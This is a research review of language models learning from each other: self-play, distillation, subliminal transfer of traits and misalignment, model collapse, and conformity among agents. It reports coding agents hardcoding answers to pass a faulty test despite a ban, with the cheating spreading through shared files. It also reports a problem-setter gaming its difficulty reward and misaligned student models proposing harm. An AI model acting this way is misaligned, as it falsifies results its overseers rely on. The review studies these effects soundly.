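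Groups of four agents first gathered wild food. Over a million episodes, they learned to remove weeds in summer and spread seeds and water in winter, and they moved around less. This happened only when wild food was scarce and agents gave enough weight to later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.999 per step, food that arrives 40 steps later, after a full summer and winter, keeps 96% of its value. With 0.9 it would keep about 1.5%, so tending a crop would hardly be worth the effort. When Hamon and colleagues made wild food scarce and then plentiful again, agents that had started farming continued to do so.

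Farming did not emerge in groups of more than about five. Hamon and colleagues attribute this to free riders, since any agent could eat the crop without having worked for it. They then let agents with high rewards reproduce, giving each offspring a copy of its parent's policy, and removed agents with low rewards. Farming now persisted as the population grew to its limit of 32.

Hamon and colleagues call this social learning and describe it as a "firewall" against cheating, but the newcomers inherited a finished policy without observing or imitating anyone. Poor performers also died, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of copying from that of selection. The result is more interesting because free riders could reproduce too.

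In both worlds, agents developed a series of behaviours that nobody had scheduled. This supports the claim that learners can create new tasks for each other, although much of the pressure to farm came from scarce food rather than rivals. Neither world supports the stronger claim of open-ended growth. The agents found ways to combine the lockable boxes, portable seeds and water-responsive crop that the designers supplied, but they could not invent new kinds of object or action, and the plants could not evolve. The pace of hide-and-seek is also discouraging, because the hiders took about 10 million games to develop a defence after the seekers began using ramps, and the seekers took another 270 million to find a way around it.

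### Language models that play against themselves

Language models have a much larger space of possible actions, since they can write any text. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, asked whether competition in simple games could improve their reasoning elsewhere. They trained small open models to play noughts and crosses, a three-card version of poker and a simple negotiation game against themselves. Before each move, the model wrote out its reasoning. The researchers then gave the models eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning, and compared self-play with training on 25,000 games by a stronger model:

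| Model | Average before | After training on expert games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

The last two models, which had already learned to follow instructions or to reason at length, gained no more than two points. Part of the base models' larger gains may therefore have come from learning to use abilities they already had.

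Training against an opponent that adapted seems to have helped. A model trained against a fixed Gemini model won none of its games at first and 62.5% later, but its gains on the reasoning tests were smaller than in self-play and levelled off. In self-play, the model's win rate against a slightly older version of itself stayed between 50% and 53%. As in backgammon, the fixed opponent was too strong at first and then too easy to exploit, so the model might have learned more from a fixed opponent closer to its starting level.

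Self-play also failed without a correction for unequal sides. In noughts and crosses, the player who moves first has an advantage. Liu and colleagues therefore kept a running average of the results for each side of each game, and subtracted it from each new result before training on it. If the first player averages 0.4, a win counts as 0.6 instead of 1, and a loss as −1.4 instead of −1. Without this correction, the models' written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and their scores on the reasoning tests fell.

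### Models that set their own problems

A fixed game limits what its players can practise. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, removed this limit by having one model both write tasks, as the proposer, and attempt them, as the solver. In most tasks, the solver has to work out a short computer program's output from its input, find an input that gives a stated output, or write a program that fits several input-output examples.

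If the solver succeeds in a fraction s of its attempts, the proposer's reward is

1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

The proposer receives a reward of 0.75 for a task that the solver gets right in two of eight attempts, and no reward for a task that the solver never gets right. The proposer therefore does best with tasks that are very hard for the solver but still possible.

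A Python interpreter runs each proposed program twice and rejects any that fails or gives two different outputs. It also supplies the correct answer, which the solver cannot change by writing a persuasive explanation for a wrong one.

Zhao and colleagues used no tasks written by people, though their starting models had already learned from large amounts of human text and code. A 7-billion-parameter coding model's scores rose from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics tests and from 56.6% to 61.6% on coding tests, and larger models gained more. The 7-billion-parameter model's overall average was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model trained on tasks people had selected.

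Training the model to pose better tasks contributed less than this suggests. In a test with a general 7-billion-parameter model, the full method raised the average score from 39.8% to 46.8%. When Zhao and colleagues rewarded only the solver's answers, the average still reached 45.4%, so most of the gain came from practising on tasks with reliable answers.

They also reported an "uh-oh moment", in which a Llama model's written reasoning stated an aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". A few such passages are not evidence of a stable goal, but the reward did not penalize them, since the interpreter checks only answers.

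### What the checker does, and why progress stalls

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, separated two jobs that a checker can do. It can filter out faulty tasks before training, and it can mark the answers. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the outputs of programs it had written, with and without the filter. In some runs, the solver earned reward for correct answers. In others, it wrote 16 answers and each earned reward for agreeing with the rest, so 16 identical wrong answers received full marks. They repeated the test in a tiny programming language in which no program has an ambiguous result:

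| Task | Solver rewarded for | Accuracy with filter | Accuracy without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python (14% before training) | Correct answers | 71% | Below 1% |
| Python | Agreement | 67% | Below 1% |
| Tiny language (53% before training) | Correct answers | 61% | 50–58% |
| Tiny language | Agreement | 60–63% | 18–38% |

Filtering out faulty tasks mattered more than marking answers accurately. Without the filter, the Python training data filled up with programs whose output varied or was ambiguous, and the solver failed even when its answers were marked accurately. When the filter let through 5% of faulty tasks, the agreement reward began to diverge from true accuracy in training, but test accuracy barely changed, so the problem was hard to notice. Test accuracy was still 65% when 20% of faulty tasks got through, but it was below 1% when 40% did.

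A strict filter kept training stable, but late in training fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks qualified for use, and the solver stopped improving once it had exhausted the stored ones. Other groups report similar limits. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) notes that most systems of this kind level off early. In *R-Diverse* (2026), the problems are worded differently but keep testing the same skills. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that standard measures of word variety do not detect this kind of stagnation.

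Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, traced the stalling to reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the intended task. They used Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. For each of 3,323 target theorems that the solver had not yet proved, a second model wrote an easier related problem. When the second model's reward depended only on difficulty, it drifted towards long, contrived statements. Late in training, more than 80% of its problems had conclusions made up of alternatives joined by "or".

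Bailey and colleagues added a third model, a guide, to score each problem for clarity and relevance to its target. They multiplied this score by the difficulty reward, so a hard but unclear or irrelevant problem received little reward. After 200 rounds, the solver, with 7 billion parameters, had proved more of the targets than a related model with 671 billion parameters proved in four attempts at each. The smaller model had trained on those same theorems, making millions of attempts in total, so the comparison shows how much repeated attempts can achieve on a fixed set, not which model is better at mathematics. People also read the generated problems and rewrote the guide's instructions to penalise the faults they found.

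Their experiments also included a problem-setter that stopped learning. The solver soon mastered the kinds of problem it produced and ran out of useful practice. This is better evidence for mutual training than the small effect in *Absolute Zero*, perhaps because the runs were much longer.

Difficulty is a crude measure of what a task teaches. *CompassPlay* (2026) rewards the proposer for tasks that would change the solver's parameters in the same direction as training on a small set of reference tasks would. Like LOLA, it chooses actions for their predicted effect on another role's learning. Compared with the difficulty reward from *Absolute Zero*, it raised average accuracy by 1.5 points on coding and 2.7 on mathematics. In Lean, it solved as many problems in total as a difficulty reward did, using 40% less computing time.

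All these methods rely at some point on an interpreter or proof checker, which many tasks lack. *J-Zero* (2026) instead trains a judge model alongside the problem-setter and solver, so that its standards can rise as the answers improve. The solver can then score higher either by answering better or by matching the judge's preferences, and the scores alone do not show which happened. Models' output tends to become less varied when they have no task or judge. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes long conversations between copies of a model that drift into the same patterns whatever the starting topic.

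## Language models trained on one another's output

In most of the self-play systems above, an interpreter or proof checker verifies the answers. Developers also train language models directly on another model's output, often without such a check. In distillation, they train a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, usually to get a cheaper model that performs nearly as well.

### How a student copies a teacher

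A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one. Suppose that both models have read "The robot crossed the river by the", and that only three words can follow:

| Next word | Teacher | Student before training | Student after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| bridge | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| ford | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| boat | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

If t is the teacher's probability for a word and s is the student's, a common measure of the gap between the models is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

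D = Σ t ln(t/s)

D is zero when the two columns match, and here it starts at 0.184. The student computes its probabilities from a score for each word. To reduce D, the training program changes each score by η(t − s), which has the same form as the delta rule in the teacher-pupil simulations. With η = 1, the scores change by +0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, and D falls to 0.071. In a real network the program changes the parameters that produce the scores, so training on one sentence also affects the student's predictions for others.

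Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, compared three ways of giving such lessons:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the student sees only the words the teacher wrote. If the teacher happens to write "ford", the student trains as if that word had a probability of 1. Over many samples the lessons average out to the same correction as in the table, but with more noise.
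- In off-policy distillation, the student trains on the teacher's text and also sees the teacher's full list of probabilities.
- In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each word by ln(t/s). "Bridge" scores +0.56 and "ford" scores −0.69, so the student becomes less likely to write "ford".

A teacher can also choose the better of two answers, or criticise a draft that the student then revises. Developers then train the student on the preferred or revised answer. In every case the student may learn more from the teacher than the developers intended.

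### Number lists from a teacher that loves owls

In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported that a student can acquire a trait from text that never mentions it. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in April 2026. Their best-known experiment went as follows:

1. They instructed GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to love owls. This made it the teacher.
2. They asked the teacher to continue lists of random numbers. Given 145, 267, 389, for example, it might add 412, 533, 654.
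3. They filtered the lists to remove any reference to the trait.
4. They fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4.1 on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned to write.
5. They asked this student about its favourite animal.

Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that the student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time. The rate was 12% for a control student whose teacher had no favourite, so training on number lists alone was not enough to produce the preference. Training on computer code also passed on the preference. When Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers across all the lists, the effect became much weaker.

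They also used a misaligned teacher, one that gives harmful answers its developers do not want. They filtered out numbers with negative associations, but the student still gave harmful answers. Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* reports that one student, asked what it would do as ruler of the world, proposed eliminating humanity. Such examples show that a student can inherit misalignment, but not how often it gives harmful answers.

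Askin and colleagues measured how much misalignment passes from one model to another through ordinary text. They fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on harmful answers to one kind of request, such as medical advice. Each of these teachers then trained a fresh copy of Llama using harmless prompts on many topics. When the teacher wrote the answers, another model removed any harmful ones before training. The original model gave coherent but misaligned answers to 7% of test questions, and the teachers to 83%. The students reached 58% with supervised fine-tuning, 67% with on-policy distillation and 72% with off-policy distillation. When the prompts were mathematics problems instead, the students' rates were between 24% and 32%, although they were trained on about six times as many examples per round.

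In the two kinds of distillation, the teacher's influence was less hidden than in the number lists, because its probabilities can favour a harmful word that never appears in the text. But these methods also let Askin and colleagues separate the teacher's effect from the text's, by training students on answers written by one misaligned model while another, the teacher, supplied the probabilities. Students averaged 52–53% misalignment when the teacher was misaligned on medical tutoring, whichever model had written the answers, and 13–16% when it was misaligned on summarising sports texts. The student's misalignment depended mainly on the teacher, so checking the text without checking the teacher is a poor way to predict it.

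### Why a shared starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues found the effect mainly when the teacher and student were the same underlying model. They explained this with an argument about a single training step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) restates the argument in a simple form.

Let Δ be the change in parameters that turned the starting model into the teacher. Let J describe how a small change in each parameter affects the outputs that the student will copy. The teacher's outputs then differ from the starting model's by about JΔ. A student that starts from the same parameters and takes one small step to close this gap changes its own parameters by

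ηJᵀJΔ

To check whether this step leads towards the teacher, multiply it by Δ:

ηΔᵀJᵀJΔ = η|JΔ|²

A square cannot be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher. It points partly towards the teacher unless the change did not affect the copied outputs.

Suppose a teacher and a student model start with the same values for their two parameters, and learning to love owls raises the teacher's first parameter by 2 and its second by 1. A number either model writes rises by 1 for each unit of the first parameter and by 3 for each unit of the second, so the teacher's number is now 2 + 3 = 5 higher than the student's. Training the student to match the teacher's number moves its parameters in the direction 5 × (1, 3) = (5, 15). The dot product of this direction with the teacher's change is 2 × 5 + 1 × 15 = 25, which is positive, so the student moves partly in the same direction as the teacher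 did. If the teacher's change was a single step in the direction that most increased its love of owls, the student's love of owls would increase too. In a student with different starting parameters, the number would depend on the parameters in another way, and matching the teacher might not increase the student's love of owls.

The argument's guarantee covers only the first training step, but real training takes many. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, followed the whole process in a small network that recognises handwritten digits, with ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher trained on the digits. The student started from the same parameters and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. Over 100 runs, the student then recognised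 an average of 55% of digits, compared with 10% expected from guessing.

The student's updates pointed very slightly towards better digit recognition in 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed that part of each update, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. The small but persistent bias therefore taught the student to read digits. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) add that noise works better than real images in this setting because it exercises more of the network.

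How much a student picks up from its teacher also depends on what it copies. Zhang and Chen trained teacher networks to recognise both digits and clothing but to confuse trousers with sandals. The students copied only the teachers' digit outputs. Small, simple students made the clothing mistake 41% as often as their teachers, wider ones made it less often, and those designed for images hardly made it at all. Transfer also weakened when the teacher had moved very far from the starting point it shared with the student.

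### Replications and disputes

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the animal experiment with open models, because OpenAI no longer offers the fine-tuning service that Cloud and colleagues used. They confirmed the effect in Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba. They also tried politicians. After training on numbers from a teacher with a preference for Donald Trump, Qwen named him in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student. But students trained on numbers from teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. Ministral-8B, a European model, showed almost no effect with any trait.

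Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving model's lists from ordinary ones, and it did barely better than chance. The signal can therefore change a student model and still be hard to find in the data.

Results with more natural text are similarly uneven. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found transfer in eight new tasks. In summarisation, one of the eight, a preference for whales almost always transferred, but a preference for giraffes never did. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the teacher only paraphrased sentences, and two of five animal preferences transferred strongly.

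Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that the effect was a product of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves computation by freezing the original parameters and training a small add-on. The size of the add-on is called its rank. In their tests, transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. In July 2026 a reply, *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, found that, with suitable settings, transfer occurred at every rank and when all the parameters were trained. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, also found the effect in a small model trained without LoRA. The effect is therefore not just a LoRA artefact, though it is sensitive to the training settings.

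Nief and colleagues also found that how often a student shows an inherited trait can depend on its opening instruction. They trained Qwen on numbers generated by a model that favoured wolves, using Qwen's standard opening instruction, which identifies it as Qwen. When tested with the same instruction, it named wolves in 50% of answers. The rate was 20% with an instruction that called it ChatGPT and 13% with no instruction, close to the untrained model's 9%. A test that uses a different opening instruction from the training data could therefore miss most of an inherited trait.

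Tang and colleagues tested whether a shared starting model is necessary. They used families of small models that differ in their random initial parameters, in the text they trained on or in the order of that text. Each student learned from number lists by a teacher with a favourite animal. The table shows how often a student gave that animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the median gain in those cases:

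| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35 points |
| Same initial parameters, different text order | 47% | 6 points |
| Different initial parameters, same text order | 16% | 2 points |
| Different initial parameters and text order | 19% | 1 point |
| Different design (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 3 points |

Transfer can occur when the teacher and student don't start from the same model, but with number lists a shared start makes a large difference. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models tended to come after long training that damaged the student's writing. With on-policy distillation, pairs of the same model had no consistent advantage. This may be partly because the teacher's probabilities can include the animal's name, since transfer fell sharply when Tang and colleagues left animal names out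 of the calculation. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that normal-looking text can transfer positive feelings, for example about New York City or Stalin, from one model family to another.

Tang and colleagues also got a result that differed from that of the original shuffling control. They replaced every number with one drawn at random, matching only how often the teacher began its lists with each number. These lists preserved 40–92% of the effect in Pythia models and 5–36% in OLMo models. So in some models, much of the signal is just the teacher's tendency to produce certain numbers more often.

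### What the student inherits

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why some traits pass from teacher to student and others do not. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. Telling a model to love cats has almost the same effect as adding such a vector, and the student learns a similar vector from the numbers the teacher generates. Cancelling the learned vector removed more than half of the student's new behaviour. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, the vector did not make Qwen name the animal, and students did not acquire the preference either. Different models represent the same idea with different vectors, which would explain why transfer between them is usually weak.

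A student model can learn an association from its teacher without adopting the teacher's attitude. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students trained on numbers came to represent unrelated images as closer to the teacher's trait, whether the teacher loved it or hated it. But students of owl-loving teachers named the owl as their favourite animal in 9% of answers, while students of owl-hating teachers never did. Every model in these experiments already knew what an owl was, and lecture notes from MIT interpret such experiments as strengthening tendencies the student already had, not as passing on new information.

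Cloud and colleagues warned that data from a misaligned model "might transfer misalignment to later versions of the model". Their experiment and its replications cover only one transfer from teacher to student, so they do not show whether a trait would fade or persist over many. In Askin and colleagues' supervised fine-tuning, the student kept about two thirds of the teacher's misalignment above the original rate of 7%. If every later generation did the same, the fifth student would be misaligned in about 17% of its answers. This is a guess that assumes a constant rate, and a weak trait may pass on more or less readily than a strong one. Later training can also remove inherited misalignment. When Askin and colleagues gave misaligned students an aligned teacher, misalignment fell almost to its original level.

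### Model collapse

Repeated training on model output can also make models worse overall, even if no model in the chain has an unwanted trait. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described this as model collapse in *Nature* in 2024. As *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025) summarises it, each model loses more of the original data, until the last one's output is uniform and often meaningless.

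Rare content disappears first. If one training text in 1,000 mentions a certain bird, and each text the model writes has the same chance of mentioning it, there is a 37% chance that none of the model's first 1,000 texts does. A model trained only on those texts then never learns about the bird. Variants are lost the same way in the neutral copying model when nobody invents anything.

Errors accumulate too. Suppose each model learns only the average sentence length from n sentences, then writes n sentences with that average for the next model. Random sampling gives the first model an expected squared error of σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of sentence lengths. Each later model adds the same amount, so the expected squared error after 100 generations is 100σ²/n.

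Now suppose that each model trains on all earlier text, including the original. The newest batch in generation t is only 1/t of the total, so it adds only 1/t² as much error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64. If each model instead gets a fraction f of fresh human text and the rest from its predecessor, the error levels off at 1/[1 − (1 − f)²] times the first. The table compares these policies after 100 generations:

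| Training data in each generation | Squared error compared with the first model |
|---|---|
| Only the last model's text | 100 |
| 1% fresh human text | 44, levelling off at 50 |
| 10% fresh human text | 5.3 |
| All earlier text, with the original | 1.6 |
| An equally large pool of only human text | 0.01 |

This toy calculation reproduces the main findings of the replies to Shumailov and colleagues. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports several studies in which adding to the real data instead of replacing it reduced the damage. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is unavoidable in a simple model when synthetic data completely replaces real data, and argues that even 1% real data changes the outcome qualitatively.

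Other researchers still find that tiny amounts of synthetic text do harm. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% can stop a model from improving as its data grows. The two sides partly mean different things by collapse. In the table, a model that trains on all earlier text is stable, but it has not improved with 100 times as much text, and its squared error is more than 160 times what the same amount of human text would give. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse by comparison with training on an equal amount of natural data. By that definition, a model can still collapse even if mixing in old data keeps it from breaking down.

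The calculation also assumes that nobody selects the text. A proof checker or a human editor adds new information by rejecting bad samples, as Pu and colleagues' filter did. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that the known remedies require developers to control the training loop, know which model wrote the text or have reliable labels. A developer who collects text from the web may be unable to do any of these.

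### Training several models together

Using several models may preserve variety that one model would lose. In *Multiagent Finetuning* (2025), Vighnesh Subramaniam, Yilun Du and colleagues had copies of one language model debate answers to problems, then fine-tuned each copy on different data from the debates. Together, the copies kept a wider range of reasoning and improved over more rounds than a single model trained on its own answers. However, the training treated the majority answer as correct, so a mistake they all shared would count as correct.

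Fleuret (2024), in *Self-Generated Culture*, used disagreement to choose the training data. He hypothesized that communicating agents that compete to show their cleverness will develop a rich culture. He trained a group of small language models (37 million parameters each) on quizzes about a 6 by 8 grid in which three coloured "birds" move in straight lines and bounce off the edges. Each quiz is a pair of pictures. A model sees one and has to predict the other, either forwards or backwards in time.

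The program repeatedly trains whichever model has the lowest accuracy. Once that model exceeds 97.5%, the models add 1,000 quizzes of their own to the shared training set. One model writes a quiz, and the others try to solve it in both directions. The quiz is added only if exactly one of them fails, so with five models, three of the four solvers must succeed. This rule excludes quizzes that every solver gets right, from which the models would learn nothing, and quizzes that none can solve, which may be random. The model that failed later trains on the quiz and can catch up with the others.

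Unlike the original quizzes, those the models produced included larger numbers of birds, birds of new shapes and birds that passed in front of one another. Variety therefore grew even though the models were training partly on their own output. Original quizzes always made up at least half of the training data, and Fleuret attributes the consistency of the new quizzes to these originals and to the models' built-in tendencies.

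Fleuret presents this as work in progress and gives examples rather than measurements. He did not compare the group with a single model that writes and filters its own quizzes, so the new patterns may not have required several models. The models could also become more alike, even as the quizzes become more varied, because they all learn from the same quizzes. He did not measure how much the models still differed.

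## Experiments on what language model agents pick up from each other's messages

The student models in the previous section changed because someone retrained them. Deployed language model agents usually learn in context instead, from the text they can read as they write, including their instructions, messages from other agents and any files they have opened. A message can therefore change an agent's behavior immediately, and can do so in plain words, unlike the hidden signals in number lists. But the context disappears when the session ends, and the next session starts with the same unchanged model.

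Shared records make such changes last because later agents can read them, as with the artefacts in Hutchins and Hazlehurst's simulation. *Mind Viruses* (2026) describes ideas that spread between agents through ordinary messages and outlasted the agents' contexts because the agents also wrote them into files. The ideas did not spread to agents that had received an explicit warning about them.

### Agreeing on a name

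Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had language models play the naming game that Steels and others had developed for robots. The group consisted of 24 copies of a model. In each round, two of them each picked one of ten letters, and both gained 100 points if the letters matched or lost 50 if they did not. Steels' robots kept a score for every word, but these agents' only record of past play was a list of their last five rounds in the prompt. The prompt did not mention that they belonged to a group.

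Every group settled on one letter, and so did groups of 200. Agents nearly always repeated a letter that had just worked and switched after a failure. This habit is enough to produce agreement but does not explain why groups settled on some letters more often than others.

Ashery and colleagues looked for the cause in a game with only two names, Q and M. With an empty memory, a Llama 3.1 agent picked M 50.8% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. A bias appeared once agents had a history, so a test of one agent with an empty context would have missed it. An agent that had played M against a partner's Q, and then Q against a partner's M, went back to M 85% of the time. With the names swapped, it went back to Q only 45% of the time. Such differences gave M a small lead by the third round, and agents then met M more often in successful rounds.

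In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) measured how models respond to each possible memory and used the results to simulate much larger groups. In small groups, chance often determined which of two words the agents settled on, whereas groups above a certain size always settled on the same one. This threshold ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the pair of words. Interaction could also reverse individual preferences. A Llama agent on its own preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

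Committed agents, which never change their choice of name, can overturn a group's convention. In one case a single committed agent in a group of 48 (2%) was enough, while in another they had to make up 67% of the group. The name that the group favoured anyway was harder to replace, and some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured name without any committed agents.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may have learned from their training data how such games end. They showed the rules to 14 models, most of which recognised a coordination game and answered that the best move after a success is to repeat it. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) points out that the strength and direction of the group's bias differ between models. The objection is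 fairly strong against the claim that agreement arises spontaneously, but weaker against the finding of a group bias, because familiarity with the game gives an agent no reason to prefer M to Q.

### Following the majority

In the naming game, agents earn points for agreeing. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, removed that incentive. They showed an agent a list of the opinions of all the others, usually 49 of them, and asked which of two opinions it wanted to support. The agent had no memory, even of its own last answer. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, one formula fitted almost all the answers:

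P = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

P is the probability of choosing opinion A, and m is the share of agents that support A minus the share that support B. The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, h measures their own leaning towards A, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.2. In an evenly divided group, an agent chooses A 69% of the time. If 40 of 50 agents support B, it chooses A only 17% of the time. According to the formula, a large group that starts with less than about 72% support for B ends up almost entirely supporting A. If it starts above that level, it settles at about 94% support for B, even though every member would lean towards A in an evenly divided group. If h is 0.3 instead, the group ends up supporting A wherever it starts.

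For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, more than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the range where a group can get stuck like this. The figure was about 60% for a small Gemini model and 30% for a small GPT-5 model. De Marzo and colleagues also added agents with a fixed opinion and later removed them. When they added 35 to a group of 50 ordinary Gemma agents, the group changed its opinion on gender self-identification and did not change back after the removal. On renewable energy, even 225 had no lasting effect. The system's only memory is a very simple shared record, the list of current opinions.

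De Marzo and colleagues call the stuck state misalignment, but they measured a departure from the group's usual preference, sometimes between options as innocuous as cats and dogs. The agents also gave no reasons for their opinions. An agent that could argue might be harder to sway, or better at swaying others.

### Cooperation passed down in prompts

The 2024 experiment in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* used models that are now old, but it is still a clear example of agents passing on advice in writing. Twelve agents played a game in which a donor could give up part of its resources and the recipient got double that amount. No two agents met twice, so a donor could gain only through its reputation. After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies, wrote modified versions and joined them in the next generation. The experiment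 ran for ten generations.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more generous over the generations, GPT-4o agents became less generous, and Gemini 1.5 Flash agents changed little. Only three of the five Claude groups developed strong cooperation. In those three, the first generation gave away 50% to 54% of its resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. This suggests that strong cooperation develops only above some threshold of initial generosity, though five runs are too few to establish this.

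The Claude agents did better when they had the option to punish others at a cost, though they hardly ever used it. The Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and ended up poorer. The written strategies also grew more elaborate, especially Claude's, which came to include rules about how the recipient had treated others. Selection contributed to this, since the program chose whose advice the newcomers read. In the next experiments, agents read whatever their teammates had left behind.

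### How a cheat spreads

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, after fixing the design and analysis of each experiment in writing. An agent here means one session of a model, counted again in every round. The experiments used six commercial models, but about 80% of the sessions used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

The agents had to write programs, and one of the tests contained a mistake. For example, the test might expect 8 when the right answer was 7. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed this test, or stop and report the problem. A cheating agent could add a line that returned 8 for that input. The instructions always banned such tricks. In most of the team experiments, agents could open a file of their teammates' code. An automatic check had marked each program in the file "accepted" if it passed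 the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not. Because correct code always failed the faulty test, the check marked it "rejected", while code that cheated to pass the tests was marked "accepted".

Agents that worked alone cheated in 7% of cases. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty. The difference came from one sentence in the team instructions, stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave this sentence to lone agents, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty file cheated, so being in a team had little to do with the first cheating.

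Later cheats did. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a separate experiment, Vaid planted accepted cheats in the file and varied their number:

| Accepted cheats in the file | gpt-5.6-luna | gpt-4.1 | gpt-5.6-terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% cheated | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

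An accepted cheat led every OpenAI model that Vaid tested, and two small open models, to cheat more. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see one.

A teammate's cheat gives an agent a method, and a label marking the cheat as accepted makes the method look permitted. To separate these effects, Vaid changed only the label. When agents saw a cheat labelled as accepted, 96% of them cheated. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered this to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the file cheated too. Rejection reduced copying but did not stop it, probably because the rejected code still showed how to pass the test. Vaid did not test the effect of deleting a rejected cheat from the file.

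The effect also carried over to a second problem with an empty file, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Most of the effect therefore seems to have depended on access to the earlier conversation.

In the largest experiment, Vaid connected 256 agents so that each saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Cheating rose from 11% in the round after its first cheat to 30% three rounds later. The rate was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. That comparison is weaker evidence than the label experiments, because only the planted cheater's neighbours were assigned at random to see a cheat. Vaid also found that 14% of agents cheated after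 seeing six honest teammates fail, with no cheat in view. The result depended heavily on the task, since all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the other problem used in these networks.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they show how a cheat spreads once it exists but provide much less evidence about how often one will appear.

### What slowed the spread

A warning from an honest agent helped most if nobody had accepted the cheat yet. With unlabelled code, 54 of 84 agents cheated, but this fell to 18 when a message in the team chat named the faulty test and the rule. A message from the cheater in favour of the trick made no difference. In teams where one of six teammates had cheated, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. In the networks, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% with warnings and 30% without.

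When the cheat had an "accepted" label, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when it had no label. The warning's placement also mattered, since a similar note in the shared file, above the honest agent's own code, had almost no effect. An agent looking for working code may pay little attention to a failed attempt, though Vaid did not test this explanation.
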